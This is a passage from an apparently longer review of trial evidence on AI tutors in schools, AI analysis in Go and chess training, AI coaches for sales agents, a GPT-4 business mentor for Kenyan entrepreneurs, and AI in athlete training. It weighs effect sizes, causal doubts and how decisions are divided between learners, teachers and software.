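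The longest trial found a small gain, but there are doubts about whether the AI caused it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. Some grades spent their daily remedial mathematics sessions using Khan Academy, a website of exercises and videos, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. Other grades continued with their usual sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or an estimated 0.14 for a pupil who took part for the whole of the second year.

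Oreopoulos and Low point out that Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains. Khan Academy replies that many pupils in the comparison group were using other learning software, so the 0.14 could be a benefit beyond what that software provides. That is a fair point about the whole programme, but it doesn't show that Khanmigo added anything to the exercises.

| Trial | What the researchers compared | Length | Result |
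|---|---|---|---|
| US undergraduates | Ordinary AI or none | One session, with another test a week later | Higher scores, with a smaller gain after a week |
| Proof course | Earlier or later access to AI | Two homework assignments | Better homework, no detectable exam gain |
| Sierra Leone | Lessons with Gemini or usual lessons | 8 weeks | +0.26 standard deviations |
| Taipei | Adaptive or fixed order of exercises | 5 months | +0.15 standard deviations |
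| Tennessee | Khan Academy with Khanmigo or usual sessions | 2 school years | +0.06 to +0.08 standard deviations a year |

The Turkish finding therefore holds in part. Students who do better work with AI haven't necessarily learned more, but a well-planned course that includes AI can improve what they do without it. How long the benefit lasts is much less certain. Chung and colleagues cite a review in which 31 of 44 studies of learning performance lasted eight weeks or less. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another review, found no significant difference in results by length of study or type of test, but with so few long studies, reviewers could easily miss a real difference.

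### Who should choose what to practise

The Taipei trial gives the best evidence for letting software choose exercises. Its algorithm used a student's chatbot conversations, code and number of serious attempts to estimate how well they understood the current topic. It then chose the next exercise from four levels of difficulty.

People still made most of the other decisions. Professors had written the course, its modules came in a fixed order, and teaching assistants checked every AI-generated exercise before students saw it. The trial compared the algorithm with a fixed list of exercises ordered from easy to hard, so it doesn't show that the algorithm chooses better than a teacher who knows the student. But a teacher with 30 pupils can't choose a new exercise for each of them every few minutes, so the realistic alternative is often a fixed list.

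The Sierra Leone trial supports letting teachers set the aims of a lesson, though it didn't test what would happen without teachers. The case for letting pupils choose their own exercises is weaker. Chung and colleagues cite research showing that students often lack the skills to direct their own learning.

It seems sensible for teachers to decide what a course covers and for software to adjust the difficulty. Teachers should also be able to overrule the software, as they could in Tennessee, because it may have no record that a pupil missed a fortnight of school.

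### Who should decide when to help

Pupils often make this decision badly. In Turkey, many asked GPT Base for the answer straight away. In Tennessee, where Khanmigo didn't give answers, pupils rarely asked for help. The typical pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

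Software can require pupils to attempt a problem before it gives a hint, and GPT Tutor's results suggest that such rules prevent harm. Software can also offer help after a mistake without being asked. On Eedi, pupils who got the first question in a unit wrong automatically received a hint or were connected to a tutor.

After Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. In a smaller experiment in the same district, they tested requiring pupils to use an AI tutor after mistakes. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

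Human tutors may be better at judging when to stop helping. The Eedi tutors often cut short LearnLM's questions because a pupil was getting frustrated. This shows what experienced teachers thought was best, but nobody tested whether it helped pupils learn more, and some of the questions the tutors cut might have been useful.

Older students may need less control. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's study could use AI however they liked and still learned more on average, but this is weak evidence for giving 13-year-olds the same freedom.

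### Who should decide whether a pupil has mastered the work

A right answer means less when a pupil had help with it. A common method called Bayesian knowledge tracing makes this precise. It treats a skill as either learned or not learned and updates the probability after each answer. Let *p* be the probability that the pupil had already learned the skill, *s* the chance that someone who has learned it makes a slip, and *g* the chance that someone who hasn't learned it gets the answer right anyway. After a right answer, the probability that the pupil had learned the skill is

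*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*].

Suppose the probability that a pupil has the skill (*p*) is 50%, the chance that a pupil with the skill answers wrongly (*s*) is 10%, and the chance that a pupil without it answers correctly (*g*) is 20%. A right answer then raises *p* to 82%. If hints let a pupil without the skill answer correctly 80% of the time, *g* is 80% and a right answer raises *p* only to 53%. A program that ignores the hints would move many pupils on too early.

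The Eedi results show that an easy standard can mislead. Pupils completed a unit as soon as they got one question right, and about 95% of those with a tutor did so after their first mistake. Yet only 61% to 66% got the first question of the next unit right. Some drop is natural because the topic was new, but a pupil who guessed would have had a good chance of completing the unit.

Pupils are poor judges of their own mastery. Those in Turkey overestimated what they had learned even though they had just taken an exam. An unaided quiz is a better measure, and software can set and mark it where answers are clearly right or wrong. The teacher should still choose the pass mark and review surprising results. None of these trials compared a teacher's judgment of mastery with a machine's, so this division of work is based on the general weakness of scores earned with help, not on a direct test. In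 subjects taught through essays, a program that decides mastery would have all the problems of AI marking.

### Who gains

AI help can make weaker pupils seem to be catching up when they aren't. In Bastani and colleagues' study in Turkey, both chatbots narrowed the gap between pupils' practice scores but didn't significantly narrow the gap between their exam scores.

In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more. The estimated effect rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation higher a pupil started. A pupil who started one standard deviation above average would therefore gain about 0.45 standard deviations, and one who started one below would gain about 0.06. Google suspects that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills held the lower-scoring pupils back. Better written explanations alone wouldn't solve this, because pupils who struggle to read can't benefit much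 from them.

Some evidence suggests that weaker or less confident students can benefit too. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, gave university students an AI system that reviewed their proofs. Those with less confidence in their ability tended to use it more, and students who used it often tended to score higher on the final exam. This is a correlation, and hard-working students may simply have used the system more and also done better on the exam.

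The evidence that AI helps is stronger for weaker tutors. With Tutor CoPilot, the pass rate on exit tickets, the short tests at the end of a lesson, rose from 56% to 65% for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The effect was smaller for better tutors. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. A school with many inexperienced tutors could therefore benefit more from giving AI to them than to experts, at least if better exit-ticket results lead to lasting learning.

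Motivated pupils have an advantage whenever use is voluntary, and low use is common. Indiana's education department ran an AI tutoring programme in 112 schools and reported less use than the schools had requested, partly because of a rushed launch and late training, according to K-12 Dive. Researchers who studied Amira, an AI reading tutor, told reporters that their biggest finding was very low take-up. Amira's makers replied that earlier research shows it works when schools use it properly, according to LA School Report. Both claims can be true, but a school needs to know what will happen with its own pupils.

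Dropouts can also distort a trial's results. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that pupils revising for GCSE science with the AI tutor Medly scored 2.6 marks, or 0.33 standard deviations, more than those who revised as usual. But 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test didn't take the last one (33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group). The result covers only the 644 who finished, who may have been more committed than the rest.

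### Does the human relationship matter?

Many teachers believe that pupils work harder for someone who knows them. According to research cited by Oreopoulos and Low, human tutoring programmes raise achievement by about 0.3 standard deviations, much more than Khanmigo did. This fits the teachers' belief, but the human programmes also gave pupils more individual attention and may have made it harder to avoid asking for help, so we can't tell how much the relationship contributed.

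*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors more closely. Students preparing for the GRE took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or without tutoring, and then took another test with different questions. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, which the researchers defined as differing by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. This suggests that AI can explain GRE questions about as well as a person can. But an hour is too short for much of a relationship to develop, or to show whether a student would keep coming back for months.

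The Eedi trial can't settle the question either. A human tutor took part in both kinds of chat, and pupils saw the same screen in each, so they had no obvious way to tell whether a person had written the messages.

Tutor CoPilot shows that teaching can improve without any visible change in the relationship between tutor and pupil. Pupils whose tutors had the tool passed more exit tickets but didn't rate their tutors as significantly more caring. However, both groups already rated their tutors highly, and pupils changed tutors too often for the tool to have much chance of improving a relationship.

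A pupil's relationship with a teacher or tutor might matter mainly because it gets the pupil to take part, but the evidence is mixed. In Sierra Leone, where teachers led the sessions, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the planned 12 hours of use. Timetabled lessons may explain this just as well as the pupils' relationships with their teachers. Oreopoulos and Low describe a study in which encouragement from human tutors got pupils to use an American reading platform more but didn't improve their achievement.

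Relationships may therefore account for part of a tutor's effect, but these trials don't show it. One of the Eedi tutors liked to greet pupils she had helped before. LearnLM couldn't do this because it had no record of earlier sessions, but a program with a memory could. Researchers could assign pupils for a term to the same human tutor, a different human tutor each week, an AI tutor that remembers them or one that doesn't, and then test them all without help. If pupils who kept the same human tutor did better than those whose tutor changed, and memory did not improve the AI tutor's results, that would be good evidence that the relationship itself helps pupils learn.

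## AI coaches and mentors for players and workers

Professional Go players may not consult a computer during a match, so every tournament game measures how well they play without AI. Records of these games go back decades, and researchers can use them to compare how experts played before and after they could study with programs that none of them could beat.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The first publicly available program stronger than any human came out in February 2017.

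Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, a program called KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The quality of the player's decision was

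100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player scored 97. Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

Programs like KataGo beat every human player, so their estimates must at least partly reflect which moves win. That makes KataGo a more credible judge than an essay-marking engine, which only has to agree with people. KataGo may still seem biased, because many of these players had studied with similar programs.

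The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move that made each game differ from every earlier game on record, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that became new at move 10 scored 50. Novelty also jumped after 2016.

These first new moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves before the programs appeared, but only 0.09 points worse afterwards. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to explore, and that exploring improved their decisions. However, each game has only one such move, about one in 60 of the moves studied, so these moves account for only about 3% of the average improvement. A new move may also lead to better moves later in the game, but the study didn't establish this, and the researchers leave the causal question open.

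### Learning or memorising

The improvement does not seem to come only from players memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40% of professionals' moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's best move also showed it, even though a memorised sequence would have been no use at that point.

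They found that moves 21 to 50 improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had diverged from every earlier game on record, so players could hardly have memorised the best move for the whole board. The trend in novelty barely changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, so players weren't just copying openings that the programs had invented.

These tests make it unlikely that memorised games explain everything, but they do less to rule out memorised parts of games. A corner sequence can recur even when the whole board position is new, and a player who had memorised it could pass most of the tests. The player would still need some understanding to know when the sequence suits the rest of the board.

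Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied 1,241 professional Go players from 2015 to 2019 in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*. Before AI Go programs became publicly available in 2017, the players' opening moves gave them a win probability that was on average 2.47 percentage points lower than the AI's best moves would have. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, perhaps because more of them used the programs, but there were no records of who used them.

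The essayist Karlsson points out that the improvement began about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around the release of Leela Zero, a free program. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier study of 1.3 million moves, concluded that players learned once they could observe an AI's reasoning as well as its moves. With Leela Zero, players could try a move of their own, see how it changed the chance of winning and look at the best reply. This explanation is plausible, but Leela Zero also gave players an unbeatable opponent at any hour, and the timing doesn't show how much each benefit contributed.

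Professionals now also play more complicated games. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on one another in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026). This "tension" rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. They link the start of the rise to early programs such as Crazy Stone. That seems doubtful, because Choi and colleagues rate those programs far below professionals, who would have had little to learn from them. In close games, humans still make more errors as fights accumulate, while the strongest programs make few errors throughout.

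### Why the best move can be poor advice

Chess players often adopt a program's recommended move and then can't follow it up, according to *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). Suppose move A gives a player a 60% chance of winning if she finds three difficult follow-up moves, and 40% if she misses any of them. She finds each one 70% of the time, so she finds all three 34% of the time. Her overall chance of winning with A is therefore about 47%. Move B needs no difficult follow-up and gives her a 55% chance. The program would recommend A, but B is better for her. An expert who finds each follow-up 95% of the time has a 57% chance with A and should play it.

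Even if a move suggested by an AI coach works once, the player learns little unless she can work out why. She can apply a reason such as "this stone weakens two groups at once" to other positions, even though that exact move may never be right again. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* trained chess programs to choose strong moves that a weaker partner could continue. It tested how well the partners played but did not test whether anyone learned.

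*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that game-playing models can now explain their moves in English. Like explanations for exam marks, these may not describe how the model actually decided. This matters less in coaching than in marking, because a true statement about the position helps the player even if it played no part in the model's decision. A false but convincing statement does harm, and weaker players are the least likely to notice the error.

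### Chess computers and online analysis

The chess computers of the late 1970s were weaker than the best players, so they served more as practice partners than as teachers. They spread in the West but not in the Soviet Union, which was short of microchips, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Mastering the Game*. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to study more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Access to a chess computer improved players' results, especially those of weaker players with few chances to train.

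Players who trained with the computers didn't meet typical human mistakes, so they didn't learn to exploit them. A coach that plays well can therefore still prepare a player badly for human opponents. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* reports the researchers' advice to train with both AI and human partners.

Anyone can now get free analysis from a chess program far stronger than the world champion. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed 52,000 people on the chess site Lichess through up to 50 practice games each. After a game, players could ask the program to rate every move and show better ones. They did so after 21% of wins but only 11% of losses, although players can usually learn more from a loss.

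Players who analysed more of their losses later played more accurately, while those who analysed more of their wins played less accurately. But motivated players were more likely to study their losses and would probably have improved anyway. Once Riedl and Bogert adjusted for motivation, they found no average benefit from the analysis. That adjustment is open to question because it relies partly on when a player first used the feature, and motivated players probably discover it sooner. The study is therefore better evidence that unadjusted comparisons exaggerate the benefit than that there is none.

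Stronger players studied their losses more often and seemed to gain more from each analysis, so free access may have widened the gap in skill. Openings also became less varied. Riedl and Bogert compared 24 site updates that mentioned analysis with 18 that didn't, and variety fell only after the updates that mentioned it. This could be consistent with the rise in novelty among Go professionals, because players can leave the old openings earlier and still converge on the same new ones.

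### Sales agents with an AI coach

AI coaches at work usually give advice without a win rate. Luo, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents*, ran randomised field experiments in which software analysed sales agents' conversations with customers and gave them feedback. Compared with coaching by human managers, the AI helped middle-ranked agents most, while the lowest- and highest-ranked agents gained little extra.

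Luo and colleagues argue that the weakest agents gained less because they received more feedback than they could absorb, and the strongest because they were the most averse to taking advice from an AI. The pattern alone doesn't prove either explanation, since top agents also have less room to improve. But when a second experiment restricted the amount of feedback, the weakest agents did significantly better, which supports the first explanation.

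In a third experiment, an AI coach combined with human managers did better than either alone. The AI analysed the data and the managers dealt with the sales agents, which fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people and AI do better together when they handle different parts of a task. The American Marketing Association's *Coaching Sales Agents?* (2020) therefore advises companies to combine the two and to design AI coaches for particular kinds of agent.

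### A business mentor in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested an AI mentor for a much broader task, running a small business. They recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, with a median age of 26 and a median of one year in business. They gave 322 randomly chosen entrepreneurs a WhatsApp assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five suggestions and could explain any of them further. The other 318 received a business guide, which hardly anyone used. The entrepreneurs reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over roughly two months.

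| Entrepreneurs | Estimated effect of the AI mentor | 95% interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All | No clear effect | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Below the median before the trial | Nearly 10% worse | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above the median before the trial | About 15% better | −0.02 to +0.38 |

The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones, because the interval for the benefit includes zero. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, which makes the difference between the two groups more credible.

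Their explanation for it is less certain. In the February 2024 draft, they said that weaker entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder problems. In later versions, they found that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Weaker entrepreneurs more often cut prices or spent on advertising, while stronger ones picked ideas that suited their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

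Better judgment or more money may explain these choices. An owner with savings can buy gaming accessories, while cutting prices may be the only suggestion that an owner without savings can afford to try. Some of the measured harm may also have been temporary, because two months is a short time for advertising to pay for itself.

### When choosing matters more than the advice

Suppose an AI mentor gives two business owners the same ten suggestions. Five would each raise profits by 3%, and the other five would each lower them by 3%. Each owner adopts four. One picks three good suggestions and one bad one and gains about 6%, while the other picks one good suggestion and three bad ones and loses about 6%.

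More generally, let *g* be the gain from a good suggestion, *h* the loss from a bad one and *q* the chance that a suggestion the owner adopts is good. Following advice helps on average only if

*qg* > (1 − *q*)*h*, or *q* > *h*/(*g* + *h*).

If a bad idea costs twice as much as a good one earns, the owner has to choose well more than two thirds of the time to make a profit. Choosing well matters less when nearly all the suggestions are good. This may be why AI has often helped weaker workers most on narrow tasks such as writing business letters, where they can use its output almost unchanged.

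A newer model than GPT-4 would probably make fewer bad suggestions, but it still couldn't account for a recent price cut at the shop next door unless the owner mentioned it. Otis and colleagues recommend giving the AI more facts about each business, setting tighter limits on what it suggests to weaker users, and providing human support for important decisions. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice.

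The Kenyan trial did not test any of these changes, and no full replication has appeared yet. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) registered a trial of a customised AI tool for entrepreneurs. The trial was due to run until November 2026 and has no results yet. Educate!, which trains young people in business, is developing a coach similar to what Otis and colleagues recommend. Users log their sales and expenses every day, the software calculates their profit and suggests next steps, and human advisers take over harder problems. Educate! has not published a trial showing that users earn more.

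### Training athletes

Japan's government has created an organisation to use AI in training Olympic and Paralympic athletes, The Straits Times' *Japan government to use AI to train athletes chasing Olympic medals* (2026) reported in December. The organisation, whose council first met on 18 November, plans to work with companies and universities to analyse the physical assessments, nutrition records and performance footage that the Japan High Performance Sport Center has collected. Officials hope to find better training methods and win more medals. They also feel that Japan has been slow to do this. Australia's swimming federation has used Amazon's technology since 2019 to analyse stroke counts and breath timing from video.

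Fujitsu, one of the companies at the first meeting, also supplies the system that gymnastics judges consult. If Japan's gymnasts could train with the same measurements, they would know before a competition which positions the system was likely to accept. That would be fair only if gymnasts from other countries could train with them too.

The gymnastics coach Tony Retrosi doubts that measurement is the important part of coaching. In *A.I. will not replace Gymnastics Coaches* (2026), he writes that AI can measure that a gymnast's handstand was 12 degrees from vertical, but the error may come from stiff shoulders, fear of going over the top, exhaustion or an argument between her parents in the car. Each cause calls for a different response, since stretching won't cure fear and extra repetitions could injure an exhausted gymnast.

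This is a good argument against an AI that sees only the angle, but a weaker one against an AI that also knows how the gymnast slept and how hard she trained that week. A busy coach can miss exhaustion too. Trust can also be a reason to prefer either the coach or the AI. A gymnast may admit fear only to a coach she has known for years, or she may hide an injury from that coach because the coach chooses the team. Riedl and Bogert suggest that people may find it easier to ask an AI for criticism because they don't risk embarrassment. But that advantage would disappear if athletes thought selectors could read what they told the AI.

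There are no trials that could settle these arguments. Neither the Japanese plan nor the Australian example comes with evidence that athletes trained with AI perform better, suffer fewer injuries or stay in the sport longer than similar athletes without it. Medal counts won't provide that evidence, since funding, talent and rivals change between Games. Elite squads are also small, and a trial with 25 athletes in each group would reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, far larger than most of those in the school trials. Researchers could detect smaller effects with the same squad by randomly choosing which skills each athlete learns with AI and which without it. Studying injuries would require larger groups, perhaps from junior clubs.

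### Who decides what

| Setting | The learner decides | The human coach decides | The AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional Go | What to study and which ideas to use in a match | Varies; some players train in national teams | How to rate each move |
| Online chess | Whether to analyse a game, and which one | Usually no coach | How to rate each move |
| Sales, AI and manager combined | What to do differently with the next customer | How to guide and encourage the agent | Which patterns in the conversations need attention |
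| Kenyan businesses | What to ask and which advice to follow | No coach | Which suggestions to offer |
| Elite sport | Whether to follow the training and report pain | The training plan, normally | Which patterns to report from the data |

In all five settings the learner, not the AI, has to perform, so the AI's influence depends on what learners do with its advice. In Kenya the AI had no formal authority over prices, but it seems to have persuaded some owners to cut theirs.

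### Advice for novices and experts

The weighting formula from the start-up contest implies that novices should defer to AI much more than experts should. If the AI's typical error is 1, a novice's is 4 and their errors are independent, the novice's own opinion should get only 6% of the weight. The opinion of an expert with a typical error of 1 should get 50%.

But a business owner can't average "cut prices" with "sell cold drinks". The AI's accuracy also depends on the question. GPT-4 may have been more accurate than a new entrepreneur about business in general but much less accurate about her customers.

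Choi and colleagues found that Go professionals of all levels benefited and that lower-ranked ones gained most, whereas weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya lost money. Two differences may help explain the contrast. Even a low-ranked Go professional is an expert, and Go programs put a reliable number on every move, so a player can see which suggestion is best without being able to judge it unaided. The Kenyan mentor's suggestions had no such numbers. Numbers aren't enough, however, since weaker chess players on Lichess also had them and made less use of them.

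Novices therefore seem to need less advice at a time and more help deciding which advice to follow. A coach could give a beginner one or two suggestions with reasons, after asking for the beginner's own idea, as the better AI tutors for pupils do. Where a bad choice would have serious consequences, a person who knows the situation should look at the suggestions before the beginner acts. Experts can use the full analysis and should be free to reject it, though they may reject too much, as the top sales agents perhaps did. The workplace experiments here support only two of these measures, limiting feedback and adding a human manager, and both results come from sales.

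A person can be an expert in one part of a job and a novice in another. A car-wash owner may know exactly what her customers want but not how to borrow money, so the AI should adjust its advice to the question as well as to her past profits.
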